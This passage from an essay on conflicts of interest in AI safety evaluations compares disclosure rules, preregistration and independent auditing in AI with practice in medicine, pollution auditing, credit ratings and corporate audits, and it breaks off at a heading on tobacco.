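A register could still deter doctors who merely fear that somebody will look. The evidence, mostly from older state laws, is mixed. Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found that disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on what doctors prescribed. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, compared doctors in Massachusetts, which introduced a law in 2009, with doctors just across the state border. Prescriptions fell in Massachusetts in all three drug classes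 they studied. They think the law made doctors watch their own behaviour more closely.

Registers have been much more useful to researchers. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) linked the federal database to prescribing records for about 280,000 doctors and found that doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug's maker, usually worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often. The study couldn't show that the meals caused this, since companies may buy meals for doctors who already like their products, but nobody could have done it on this scale without the register. In 2018, journalists at ProPublica and The New York Times used the same database to show that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading cancer hospital, had failed to disclose millions of dollars in company payments in his papers, and he resigned within days.

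AI has no such register. The closest equivalent is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. The AI companies ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, several of them worked for more than one company, and some received money from companies they helped to evaluate. But the paper covers only ties that evaluators and funders disclosed, a weakness the orthopaedic study avoided.

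### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known failure of disclosure in AI testing involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI, a research group, announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. On the same day Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

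OpenAI had commissioned the FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), the company owned 300 of them and could see the questions and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

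Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six of the main contributors told her they hadn't known that OpenAI would have this access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Readers could still reinterpret the scores after the late disclosure, but it harmed the mathematicians because they couldn't take back problems they had already written. Arguments about warning readers can easily overlook this harm.

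Epoch apologised and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also planned a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. There are innocent explanations for the gap between this score and OpenAI's. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power on a somewhat different set of problems. Nobody has shown that the company trained on the answers.

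FrontierMath measures capability, and OpenAI wanted a high score, so its incentive was the reverse of the one in most safety tests. The case is still useful for deciding what evaluators should disclose. A prompt footnote about OpenAI's funding would have satisfied most journals, but it would have omitted the more important fact that the company being tested could see the questions and answers.

### The evaluators' own standard

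A year later, evaluators wrote a disclosure standard of their own, with a checklist that they fill in themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published *AEF-1* on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to it.

SecureBio, an evaluator that tests what models can do in biology, also helped to write AEF-1, and has published an account of how it meets each part:

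| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio says it does |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a version of the model without safety training or filters, lists the versions it received, and says publicly if its access was too limited |
| Conflicts of interest | Refuses payment that depends on results, and reports any funding, or the lack of it, in every public report |
| Control of the analysis | Chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports |
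| Methods and results | Publishes which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and what it found |
| Sensitive information | Lets the company identify confidential business information, but not remove unfavourable findings, and says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

Section 2.2 of the standard requires that the company being evaluated have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under section 2.3, the evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 covers disclosure of any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. Its checklist includes shares in the company or its competitors, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

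Much of this disclosure would have helped with FrontierMath, where the main problems were undisclosed funding and access. It also goes beyond the norm for medical journals, which rarely require researchers to say which information their sponsor refused to give them.

#### Bak-Coleman's objections

In his second post about the Forum, published on 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman objects that the checklist covers only *simultaneous* employment. Someone who leaves OpenAI on a Friday and starts evaluating its models the following Monday can truthfully answer "no", as can someone who has a job offer from the company.

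Medical and scientific journals require authors to disclose past interests within a set period. PNAS treats interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. The standard form for medical journals covers three years, and Teimouri and colleagues used it to declare that they had no relevant ties. An evaluator who left OpenAI in December 2026 would have to declare the job in medical papers until December 2029 and in PNAS until December 2030, but the AEF-1 employment item would not apply.

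Bak-Coleman's examples suggest that this matters in practice. METR's report on four AI companies, including OpenAI, credits someone who had recently left OpenAI, but the attached checklist doesn't show that connection. Someone who co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI on the risks of persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the model's system card. While METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of METR's evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, yet METR correctly answered "no" to the employment question.

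Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures of the job talks, so METR seems to have told readers about them although no item on the checklist required it. METR deserves credit for that, but the checklist is flawed, because a less candid evaluator could have given the same answers and disclosed nothing more.

He also points out that section 2.2 bars control only by the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, and vice versa. His example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic and is now evaluating OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar the work. Bak-Coleman accepts that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about competitors when they write treatment guidelines.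 A panel member with ties to the maker of a rival drug can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

Bak-Coleman's remaining complaints are about relatives, friends and donors. In a hypothetical example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator funded by their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. He also objects that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

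The Forum doesn't appear to have replied in the two days since. Its best reply would probably be that section 2.4 requires people to disclose relevant conflicts, which surely include a job offer from one's sister. But the meat studies give reason to doubt that a general requirement is enough. Almost half of the researchers funded by the meat industry declared no conflict, and most of them had probably seen a form with a general question about conflicts. People are more likely to report a job offer if the form has a line for job offers.

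Some members already go further than the standard. SecureBio bars control by *any* AI developer, which deals with the objection about competitors. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose money from a company's immediate competitors and their employees. But its rule on which staff may not evaluate a developer also covers only current conflicts.

These gaps would be easy to fix. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the medical editors' policy on conflicts takes about one, and that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI. Copying the journals' three-year rule would add one line and would still let former employees do evaluations, which matters because much of the field's expertise comes from the companies.

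### Saying who could profit, and how

A conflict statement is more useful when it connects the money to particular claims. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda written largely by staff at RAND and the company Irregular, does this unusually well. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI companies and governments. The conflict statement lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including specifications for testing AI security and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the agenda's rankings, and that two authors own part of the company. It gives similar details about an author who co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

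Specifications for security testing ranked second among the agenda's most cost-effective priorities, and auditing protocols ranked seventh in importance. This disclosure tells someone deciding whether to fund either one to look for support from people who don't sell such services. A disclosure saying only that some authors work in the AI industry would also have been true, but it would have given that reader almost no help.

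The conflict statement is incomplete. Another author works for Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that could also gain from more spending on AI security. This affiliation appears on the title page, but the statement doesn't discuss it.

RAND also gave the statement to the agenda's peer reviewers and asked them whether the methods or recommendations favoured the conflicted authors. Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research which found that reviewers look harder at a paper when they know about its authors' conflicts. The trial at the emergency medicine journal found no such effect. RAND's version may work better because its reviewers had to answer specific questions about bias, while the journal's reviewers only received the disclosures.

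### What an evaluation report should disclose

Any AI evaluation report should include several of these details. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, proposes reporting six kinds of context: who the auditors are, what they covered, their methods, their resources and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Companies and evaluators could add sections on these to the system cards they already publish.

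A good statement from an imaginary evaluator might read like this:

> The company did not pay us, but it gave us computing credits worth $300,000. Its current and former employees provided 12% of our income last year, and employees of its competitors provided 5%. Two of our nine staff on this project worked for the company in the past three years. A third staff member began discussing a job there in May, and we moved her to other work. We asked for access to four systems and received three. The company requested six redactions, and one of them removed evidence that mattered to our conclusion about monitoring. The company will decide in March whether to renew our access.

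Most of a conflict-of-interest disclosure is easy to write, and evaluators have already published some of the harder parts. In an appendix to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It also listed two criticisms it had dropped because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

A conflict statement adds much less for the two-thirds of evaluations that companies run themselves, because readers already know that a company such as OpenAI has an interest in its own models. Readers would learn more if the company disclosed how many versions it tested, which tests it abandoned, and whether the staff who judged the risk own shares whose value depends on the release.

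Even complete disclosure does not remove the bias from a report. All 63 industry-funded meat studies disclosed their funding, yet they still favoured meat far more often than independently funded studies did. Teimouri and colleagues could measure this gap because the funding was disclosed. No experiment seems to have tested whether requiring researchers or AI evaluators to disclose their conflicts leads them to publish more accurate conclusions. Teimouri and colleagues call transparency a minimum and would rather reduce the conflicts themselves. AI companies and their evaluators have so far made more progress on disclosing their conflicts than on removing them.

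## Whether fixing the test in advance reduces bias

*Preregistration* gives a team with a conflict of interest fewer chances to be swayed by it, whereas disclosure leaves readers to guess how the conflict affected the study. The team publishes its question, method and planned analysis before it sees any data, so readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Evidence from medicine and psychology suggests that this can help, but only if someone makes the comparison, and often nobody does. AI companies similarly set danger thresholds before testing a model, but these are much vaguer than a research plan, and Anthropic has changed its own repeatedly.

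### What a plan prevents

Suppose the cereal team measures ten outcomes, including cholesterol, blood pressure and weight. The cereal affects none of them, but each has a 5% chance of favouring it by luck. If the outcomes are independent, a team that can pick its main outcome afterwards has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of having a favourable result to report. If it has to name cholesterol in advance, the chance falls to 5%.

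Medical researchers commit to their main and secondary outcomes in advance by entering them in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. The register dates the entry and keeps any later versions. A fuller plan also settles which participants to leave out and which statistical test to use. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) uses Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University as an example of what can happen without such a plan. The laboratory became famous for findings such as larger plates making people overeat. Investigators then found that it had often sliced and reanalysed its data until it got a statistically significant result. Journals retracted 18 of its papers, and Wansink resigned.

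A register also shows that some studies are missing. If a company registers a trial and no paper follows, readers can at least ask what happened. A *registered report* goes further, because a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow it. Both then have little reason to withhold a disappointing result.

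Neither method stops a funder from choosing a convenient question or comparison. If a beef producer plans to compare lean beef with pastries, the reviewers of a registered report might object in time to change the plan, but a register would only record it.

### The record in medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded mainly by one US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was publicly registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only two (8%) showed a benefit.

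Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to call that measure their main outcome, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, almost the rate among the earlier trials.

But registration began at about the same time for all these trials, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared treatments with tougher alternatives, because the share using a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. They say they can't show that registration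 caused the drop, and their figures on deaths give a little reason to doubt that it did. Five of the earlier trials found that the treatment reduced deaths from all causes, compared with at most one of the later trials. Researchers can't easily redefine death, so the later treatments may have worked less well, though a difference this small could be chance.

At least 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry money or donated drugs, yet they produced very few favourable results. This is mildly encouraging evidence that registration can reduce funding bias, but a public institute ran these trials, so they don't show what registration does when a company runs the trial itself.

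The contrast in psychology is just as large. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may save registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would explain part of the gap. But 96% is suspiciously high even without the comparison. Psychologists often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and at that rate they would confirm only about 80% of their hypotheses even if every one were true.

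Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish seems to reduce bias less than registered reports do. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology papers with 193 similar papers that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but 69% of their results were positive, compared with 68% in the other papers. These similar rates suggest that much of the benefit of registered reports comes from the promise to publish or from the early review, although the comparisons for registered reports and for preregistration counted results differently.

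Researchers also depart from their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed rules that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and 23 of the letters were published, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*.

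Many of these 58 breaches were probably minor, since an undeclared secondary outcome counted as one. More seriously, 13 trials left out a planned main outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge anyone's motives, but they cite an earlier review in which switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials where researchers had checked for this. They counted a change as correct if the trial's researchers declared it, and they declared two additions to their own study plan.

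Nutrition research gives no clear sign that publishing a protocol in advance reduces bias. Gkiouras and colleagues found that most papers in the three nutrition journals they studied had a published protocol, mainly because the randomised trials did. Papers with a protocol reported significant findings about as often as papers without one. But the researchers recorded only whether a protocol existed, not whether the authors had followed it. When a paper used several scales to measure the same thing without identifying the best one, they recorded the significant result, which could hide some of the benefit of a protocol.

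### Danger thresholds as advance commitments

A company that defines a dangerous level of capability before it has a model that might reach it has done part of what a medical researcher does. Anthropic's version is a voluntary policy first published in September 2023. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a log of changes, and these are some of the ones that loosened it:

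| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An argument that a model is far enough from a threshold replaced tests specified in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
| October 2024 | A set level of autonomy now prompted more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | That level didn't justify the stronger safeguards |
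| October 2024 | The longest interval between full assessments rose from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time to do it well |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was more likely to come through broken safeguards |
| February 2026 | Public goals replaced the commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready | If one company paused, less careful rivals could set the pace |
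| July 2026 | A narrower definition of when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |

The log also records additions, such as a new threshold for AI research in 2024 and outside review of risk reports in 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the February rewrite didn't lower any safeguard already in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive questioning why one company should bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead."

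Before the July change, Anthropic had said the threshold would be crossed if AI doubled the rate of progress, so that one year brought as much progress as two had before. Suppose a measure of capability has been growing ninefold a year. Other sources of progress then slow, and growth would fall to threefold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Two years of threefold growth also make ninefold, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Under the July wording, this doesn't cross the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasonably argues that a steady pace needn't lead to a runaway one. But METR later thought it plausible that models from the middle of that month had crossed an early warning threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic's own data prompted the change, but a drug company that redefined its main outcome so late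 would still struggle to convince readers that it hadn't looked at the results first.

Anthropic does rather well by the standard Goldacre and colleagues applied to medical trials, because it declares its changes and gives reasons. Anthropic (2026) also admits, on its page of policy updates, that it fell short of the policy's first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the autonomy tasks the policy specified, and left out some basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts. It judged that none of this created more than minimal risk. Other companies may have changed their thresholds just as much and documented it less. OpenAI, for instance, dropped persuasion from its framework.

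Even an unchanged threshold is an incomplete plan unless the developer also specifies which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic now says it can't give very specific detail on these in advance. This is like registering the claim that oat cereal is good for the heart without naming cholesterol as the outcome to be measured. Anthropic's reasons are mostly practical. Announcing the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended.

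Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives a more revealing reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to pause, at great cost to the company, and he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he expects more honest risk reports now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a pause.

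I think he is right about the pressure, but that doesn't mean companies should stop specifying tests in advance. Medical preregistration commits researchers to a measurement and an analysis, not to withdrawing the drug if it fails. An AI company could likewise publish which score it would consider dangerous without promising a particular response. Critics who want companies to bind themselves would find this too weak, but it would at least keep the cost of a pause from influencing the debate over what the score means.

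### Evaluations with a published plan

A few researchers have preregistered tests of AI models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked whether models score differently on safety benchmarks when other software manages their work, for example by splitting a question among several copies of the model. Gringras posted the main plan on a public archive, tested six models on four benchmarks, and scored 60,112 responses. Under the plan, a difference within two percentage points would count as practically none. Two of the three kinds of software stayed within that margin on average, while splitting up questions lowered safety scores by 7.3 points.

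The study also shows how much freedom evaluators have without a plan. Gringras used an AI model to judge some of the answers. Searching for refusal keywords instead would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed some safety scores by 5 to 20 points.

Gringras registered a plan with a set of questions to test whether models flatter their users, then realised that the questions didn't test a safety property. He kept them as a comparison and added a different set in a public addendum, which produced a better study than a rigid rule against changes would have.

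*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) was stricter, locking the exact prompts, the pass marks and the programs for judging answers in a file whose history shows every edit before any data were collected. But that study tested physics and Gringras tested traits such as bias and flattery, so neither measured whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Among leading companies, Anthropic may have come closest with the autonomy tasks in its first policy, though it later replaced those tasks.

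Reporting standards have begun to include questions about what was decided before testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to state which results would have changed their conclusion about a model's chemical and biological abilities, and whether they wrote this down beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a similar question about the test's design. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes fixing the categories of harm, the sampling and the decision rule before a company decides whether to release the model.

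### Changing models, leaked questions and elicitation

Companies update models so often that a plan written for one version may be out of date by the time anyone runs the test. Thomas and colleagues propose using these frequent updates to keep researchers from tuning their prompts to the model they test. Researchers who use a language model as a measuring tool would fix their prompts and settings, then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards.

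Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with known answers. In one task, models had to say whether people or AI had written a set of scientific peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. A prompt counted as "hacked" if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, about 74% of the hacks failed on the next model released. On a second task, comparing food diaries, 73% failed. They also preregistered a test on a model that hadn't yet come out, and six of seven hacks failed.

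About a quarter of the hacks still worked, and the protection was weaker when the next model had to come from the same company. This matters for system cards because a company can practise on early versions of the model it is about to test, and hacks that work on those versions will probably work on the finished one.

A fully public plan can also spoil the test, because the questions may end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. An inflated score would exaggerate the danger on a test of dangerous knowledge, but make the model look safer than it is on a test of honesty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies hold some of the questions and control access to them. Evaluators can publish the number and type of questions, the scoring and the pass mark while keeping the questions private.

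Elicitation is harder to plan, because good evaluators discover what works as they go. Anthropic dropped a rule that set the computing power for elicitation at 1% of the total, partly because new research can make specific methods obsolete. But evaluators can still decide in advance how hard they will try. For example, they could commit to at least three weeks of work on practice questions, and to continuing until three successive improvements have each raised the score by less than two points. They would then run the best method once on fresh questions, and would have to disclose if they had stopped work earlier than planned.

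### A sealed plan

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, which then vouches for them. A company could do the same with a plan. Suppose an imaginary company expects to release a model in May and wants to know whether it could break into office networks. On 1 March the company sends a government institute a file with these commitments:

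- It will test a helpful-only version of the finished model on 100 secret tasks, with ten attempts at each.
- It will follow the elicitation rule above.
- If the model solves fewer than 20 tasks, the company will call the risk "low". If it solves 20 or more, it won't.
- It will report every version of the model that it tests.

The institute keeps the file and publishes its subject, its date and the day the institute will open it. It also publishes the file's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the contents. Changing even a comma would change the fingerprint, so neither the company nor the institute could edit the plan unnoticed.

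In April the model solves 22 of the 100 tasks. The staff then notice that solutions to eight of the tasks are online, and that the model solved seven of them. If they drop all eight, the score becomes 15 out of 92, or 16%, which is below the pass mark. They may be right to drop them. Without a sealed plan, the staff might report only the 16% in the system card and call the risk low. A sealed plan requires them to report the 22% first, then the 16% and the reason for the change. The institute can examine the eight tasks and ask whether the staff looked equally hard for faulty tasks that the model had failed.

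The company could still cheat before 1 March by trying 300 tasks in private and registering the 100 on which an early version of its model did worst. This problem makes Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that preregistration binds companies at all. The institute could largely prevent it by keeping its own stock of tasks and drawing 100 at random after the company has lodged its plan. The institute would also have to announce every file it receives and open all of them on the due date. Otherwise the company could lodge five plans with pass marks from 10 to 30 and reveal whichever one its model had passed.

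Somebody would then have to compare the plan with the system card. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours to make this kind of comparison for each medical trial, much less time than weeks of testing. When the institute opens the file, it could publish everything except the tasks, so that it could reuse them.

With the test fixed in advance, the company could still choose to test only for hacking and not for persuasion, and the pass mark of 20 might be far too generous. But the institute could object to both choices in March, before anyone knew how the model would score.

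## Whether changing who pays and who picks the evaluator reduces bias

A sealed plan limits what a company can do with a test, but the company still chooses its evaluators and often pays them. Other industries have tried removing one or both of these powers. In the best test so far, an experiment on pollution audits in India, false reports fell by about 80%, but the experiment changed several things at once. Where industry has kept paying, the results have ranged from fairly good to fraudulent.

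### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and a certificate that they could lose for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But auditors, factories and regulators all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

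Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the factories carried on as before. At the rest, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
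- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories over the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges measured 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Someone inventing a number would have reason to pick one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

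Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It didn't end false reporting, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come only from honest firms joining the new scheme. The same firms became more truthful when the terms of their work changed, which matters for AI because people often argue about whether particular evaluators are trustworthy.

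The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network that Duflo co-founded, gives the fall as 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit but ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect by nearly half, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings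 were real.

The measures were tested as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, presumably because they thought someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomised, but together they suggest that checking and bonuses accounted for a good part of the improvement. The measures probably also depended on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable however the auditors were paid. And a randomly assigned auditor whom nobody checked could still skip the sampling and keep the fee, or take a bribe.

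In 2015 Gujarat extended the scheme to the whole state. Factories now pay for audits again, but the cost is fixed and software assigns the auditors at random, so a factory can't use its money to reward a lenient auditor. J-PAL describes no second experiment on the statewide version, and Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade if the people checking the auditors began to collude with them.

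India then adopted part of the idea nationally. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, the new rules assign auditors at random and bar those with links to the project. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) adds that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. If factories negotiate fees with their assigned auditors, they will regain some of the influence that Gujarat took away.

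### When industry keeps paying

#### Carmakers and the Health Effects Institute

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study what vehicle exhaust does to people. The EPA supplies half of its core funds, according to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, and the industry is the other main sponsor. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US government's audit office (GAO), counted 24 car and engine makers among the funders.

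The sponsors of the Health Effects Institute, which include carmakers, have little say over its research. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the institute's board, but the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting them. One committee chooses research projects by open competition. The other reviews the finished work, and the institute publishes every result, favourable or not, with that committee's commentary.

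The institute's hardest test came in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on them when it tightened its limits in 1997. Industry groups wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. The institute obtained the data for a new team, which reported in 2000 that it had largely reproduced the findings. Half the institute's core funding came from an industry that would have benefited if the team had found serious mistakes.

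That is encouraging, but it is a single case, and there is no similar institute with different funding to compare it with. Most of the praise for the institute also comes from people involved in it. The Health Effects Institute (2025) credits its own research with a critical role in US air quality standards. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) calls the science impartial, but the EPA helped found the partnership.

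#### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. American investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's was charging issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, it raised its ratings and the difference disappeared. The increases were mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, so it is unlikely that Standard & Poor's had simply become more optimistic about bonds in general.

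Later studies had similar findings. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams at a single agency that rated bundled debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them.

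These studies can't separate the effect of paying from the effect of choosing, because an issuer that pays for a rating can also take its business elsewhere. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken that would have separated paying from choosing. A board would have assigned an agency to rate each new bundle of debts, and the issuer would still have paid. Congress replaced the proposal in the final law with a requirement to study the idea, and regulators never set up the board. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to be accurate, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own opinion. Gujarat's bonuses partly answer the first objection but not the second.

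#### Company auditors

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from selling it other services as from the audit. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires and dismisses the auditor. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine or ban them. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so none of them can punish it by withdrawing money.

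The inspections seem to help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board could not inspect because their governments refused to allow it. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to report weak financial controls and to warn that a client might not survive. Countries that block inspections may differ in other ways, but auditors have an obvious reason to be more careful when someone may check their work.

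Inspection works only if the auditor doesn't know where the inspectors will look. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges, including that it had used leaked lists of upcoming inspections to improve its paperwork beforehand. The lists came from the oversight board's staff, some of whom had moved to KPMG.

Three former heads of the US financial regulator had also supported making companies change their audit firm every few years, but Congress didn't adopt this. Gujarat's old system suggests it might have made less difference than they hoped. Factories there had to change auditors every three years, but the audits were still full of false readings because each new auditor wanted the factory's business as much as the last one had.

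#### Tobacco

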